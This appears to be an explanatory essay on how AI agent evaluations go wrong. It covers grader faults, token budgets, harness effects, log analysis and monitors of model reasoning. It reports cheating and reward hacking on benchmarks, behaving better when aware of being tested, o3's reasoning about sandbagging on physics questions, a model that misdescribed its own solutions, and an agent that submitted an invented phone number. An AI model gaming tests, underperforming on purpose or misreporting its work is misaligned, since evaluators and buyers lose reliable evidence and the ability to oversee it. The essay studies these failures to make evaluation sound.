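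The newest models seem to cheat much less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that concluded this about the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives results from a benchmark of tasks built to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest average cheating rate, at about 10%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest, at about 30%.

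Some of that improvement may come from the model recognising when it is being tested. When peralice added a line to one task's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weakness in the grader of an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a temptation. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. METR raised a related concern in its evaluation of Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection.

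### Failing at work the system can do

An evaluator can also cause a false failure by stopping a run too early. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, cites a published evaluation in which the success rate of cybersecurity agents rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they used, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time with 10 million tokens and each tenfold increase adds 15 points, an evaluator who allows 100 million tokens will report 45% for the same agent.

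Missing or faulty tools also cause false failures. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool improved performance by over 10%. A CAPTCHA can have the same effect as a missing tool.

Graders also reject correct work, as OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified. METR discovered a scoring bug in HCAST that had caused it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict limits on acceptable answers led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Evaluators often score refusals as failures too. Refusals are easy to spot when the model says it won't do the task, but sometimes it stops working without explanation.

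Finally, a model may fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some incorrectly. In another case it considered underperforming but answered honestly. An evaluator can't tell deliberate failure from inability by the score alone.

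### Why a failure proves less than a success

Kapoor and colleagues argue that in a capability evaluation it doesn't matter whether an agent knows it is being tested, because an agent that completes the task has shown that it can. They told the agent in their app-store experiment that it was being evaluated, partly because they feared it would otherwise avoid asking for permitted help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

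This holds only for a genuine success. If an agent cheats less when it knows it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 apparently did, that knowledge affects which passes are genuine. Knowing may also make an agent work harder. In that case the agent still has the ability, but a firm that buys the agent can't be sure it will use that ability in everyday work.

A failure shows only that this setup, with this prompt, budget and grader, did not bring out the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can do the accounts. In a sound setup, a capable agent passes 80% of the time, and an incapable one passes 10% of the time by taking a shortcut. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the setup has a fault, such as a missing tool, that guarantees a capable agent will fail.

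| Probability that the agent is capable | Sound setup | Even chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one pass | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| After two failures in the same setup | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The possible fault barely weakens the evidence from a pass, but it removes most of the evidence from a failure. Running the test again doesn't help much, because the same fault would spoil the second attempt. The evaluator has to change the setup or find and fix the fault. The same applies when someone uses a failed targeted test to rule out a dangerous ability.

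METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how evaluators try to rule out other explanations for a test result. METR had access to the model for four weeks before its release and used time-horizon tests to judge whether it could carry out any of three main kinds of dangerous activity. A low result would have meant little if the model had been holding back, so METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. It also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions increased METR's confidence that neither the test results nor the review was misleading.

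The review depends on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning. METR had some evidence for this from a separate study, in which models used clues to answer questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one. But getting an answer wrong on purpose probably takes much less reasoning than working through a complicated clue, so a monitor might miss deliberate wrong answers more often.

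In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex harness for outside assessors, and both the final model and a version it called "railfree". This kind of access helps assessors check several explanations for a failure. Reasoning can reveal sandbagging, the developer's own harness may bring out more of the model's ability than a generic one, and a version with fewer safeguards should refuse less. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

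METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that conclusion on other benchmarks and the trend rather than on a clear record of failures, because cheating had made the time horizon unreliable. OpenAI, the company METR was evaluating, also supplied some of the evidence and had the right to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

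### Whose ability it is

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. That month, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified the result. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. The standard setup allows a comparison with other models under the same conditions. The adapted setup shows that Astra can solve every task under at least one set of conditions, so its failures on the standard setup were not evidence that it couldn't solve those tasks. How much of the 29.7-point difference to credit to the model depends on what the adaptation supplied. If it only let Astra keep its own notes, the model still solved the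 tasks, but if it contained strategies for these particular environments, some of the ability came from whoever wrote them.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models. They tested three models with three harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the agent's history, simplified its tools and retried failed commands. The full one also checked each step, detected repetitive loops and could return to an earlier state.

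| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance due to the harness was 7.8 times that due to the model. Each model came first with one of the three harnesses, so any of them could have topped a leaderboard, depending on the harness used.

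The design favoured this result, though. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose different harnesses, one of them stripped of features that most real agents have. They accept that the ratio isn't universal and limit their argument to long tasks and comparable models. Comparing GPT-4 with Astra would give a very different ratio.

The changes in rank may also be partly due to chance. If a third of the variation between single runs came from luck, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its time horizon, each score in the table would have a standard error of about 2 points. Kimi K2.6's half-point lead with the improved harness would then be too small to distinguish from chance. GLM-5.1's 13-point gain is much too large for chance to explain.

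Public results also suggest that a model's score depends partly on the software around it. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. With the standard harness, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other. In another case they cite, cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%, so more software isn't always better.

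Zhang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that reliability is a property of the whole agent. A model receives only the text that the harness gives it, and it retains nothing from one step to the next unless the harness supplies it again. They therefore attribute recovery from errors to the harness, and say that a better model can make errors rarer but can't improve the response to them. This goes too far, because if the harness passes on an error message, a capable model can work out what went wrong and try something else, while a weaker one may repeat the same command.

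The argument for crediting the model is that most harnesses are ordinary software that can't do accounts. An evaluator could put a model from 2023 in the best harness of 2026 and still get bad accounts. Defining capability as reliable success under at least one set of background conditions also supports crediting the model, since the harness can be one of those conditions. But this definition would give absurd results if it allowed any harness. A programmer could write rules for classifying every invoice the firm has ever received and leave the model to add up the totals. An evaluator could detect this by swapping in a weaker model, because the score would hardly change.

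When a better model and a better harness help each other, no single division of the credit is correct. Suppose an agent completes the accounts at these rates:

| | Basic harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 40% |
| Newer model | 30% | 80% |

Replacing both the model and the harness raises the success rate by 60 points. If the developer changes the model first, the model adds 10 points and the harness adds 50. If she changes the harness first, the harness adds 20 and the model adds 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each component's contribution across the two orders, which gives the model 25 points and the harness 35. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict the effect of the next model.

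Chen and colleagues consider the division between model and harness one of the most important open problems in measuring long tasks, but many decisions don't depend on solving it. As with further training, a firm buying an agent cares about the product as sold, while a regulator should allow for the best harness that someone might plausibly build. Researchers comparing models need to use the same harness for all of them or, as Zhang and colleagues propose, test a grid of models and harnesses. Either way, they have to disclose what they used.

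Results should also be reported with the budget and any human help. A harness that makes ten attempts and keeps the best one may beat a better model that gets one attempt. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a language model to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained model could do longer calculations than any in its training, but this result reflects the combined ability of the people and the agent.

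People can also contribute before the run starts. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of a popular web framework for about $1,100, but the work relied heavily on existing human-made tests and infrastructure, according to later analyses. An agent that gets a precise test for every feature has an easier job than one that must work out what the software should do. Even in the app-store experiment, where the agent worked with little help, people spent about eight hours preparing its computer and accounts.

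### Reading the records

A record of the agent's actions, usually called a log or transcript, can show things the score leaves out, such as whether the agent copied an answer, lacked a tool or got a right result that the grader rejected. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats checking logs for such problems as quality control. Before interpreting the logs of 40 cybersecurity challenges, it describes the tasks, the computing environment and what the agents knew about their situation.

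Kirgis and colleagues tested the approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acting as an airline's customer-service representative talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse. Then they gave two judge models the prompt, the log, the submission and the official answer, but not the official grade, and asked whether the submission deserved to pass. People checked the judges' conclusions.

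They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or grading contained errors. The main score was the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since half the tasks were faulty, the average on those must have been only about 1.6%.

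The doubling doesn't mean that the agents would have scored 40% on repaired versions of those tasks, because Kirgis and colleagues started their search with low-scoring tasks, some of which may have been difficult as well as faulty. But another team had independently found many of the same faults, so Kirgis and colleagues were probably not just excusing failures.

The logs also revealed weaknesses that weren't visible in the score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them by score alone might have paid many refunds it didn't owe.

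Evaluators can tell only from the log whether an unexpected shortcut shows ability or exploits a flaw in the test. If the task is to get the accounts right and the agent finds a quicker method than the evaluator had in mind, the evaluator shouldn't mark it down. But a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test won't be available when the agent works for a real firm, so the objection that only the result matters is only partly right. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a suspect behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score.

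The main difficulty is the length of the logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens for one long task, according to Kapoor and colleagues. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read 100 million tokens. Evaluators therefore rely on models to do most of the reading. Using models to check models is somewhat circular, but looking for a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human reviewers and found that the judge was very good at spotting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

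Cheating is harder to identify in less clear cases. METR's two methods for finding cheating by o3 both produced many false alarms. False alarms can easily outnumber correct detections when cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of a thousand runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged runs will be honest. Unless someone checks every flagged run, the evaluator will count real successes as failures.

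Monitors also miss things. AISI tested its monitor against examples of cheating that people had found and still treats its rates as lower bounds. Peralice at first took Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions incorrectly. In the app-store experiment, nobody noticed the invented phone number until a later review, after the agent had submitted it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs so that others can look for what the first readers missed. But a full log usually reveals the task and often its solution, so evaluators who want to reuse a private test can't publish its full logs. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent researchers controlled access to the rest.
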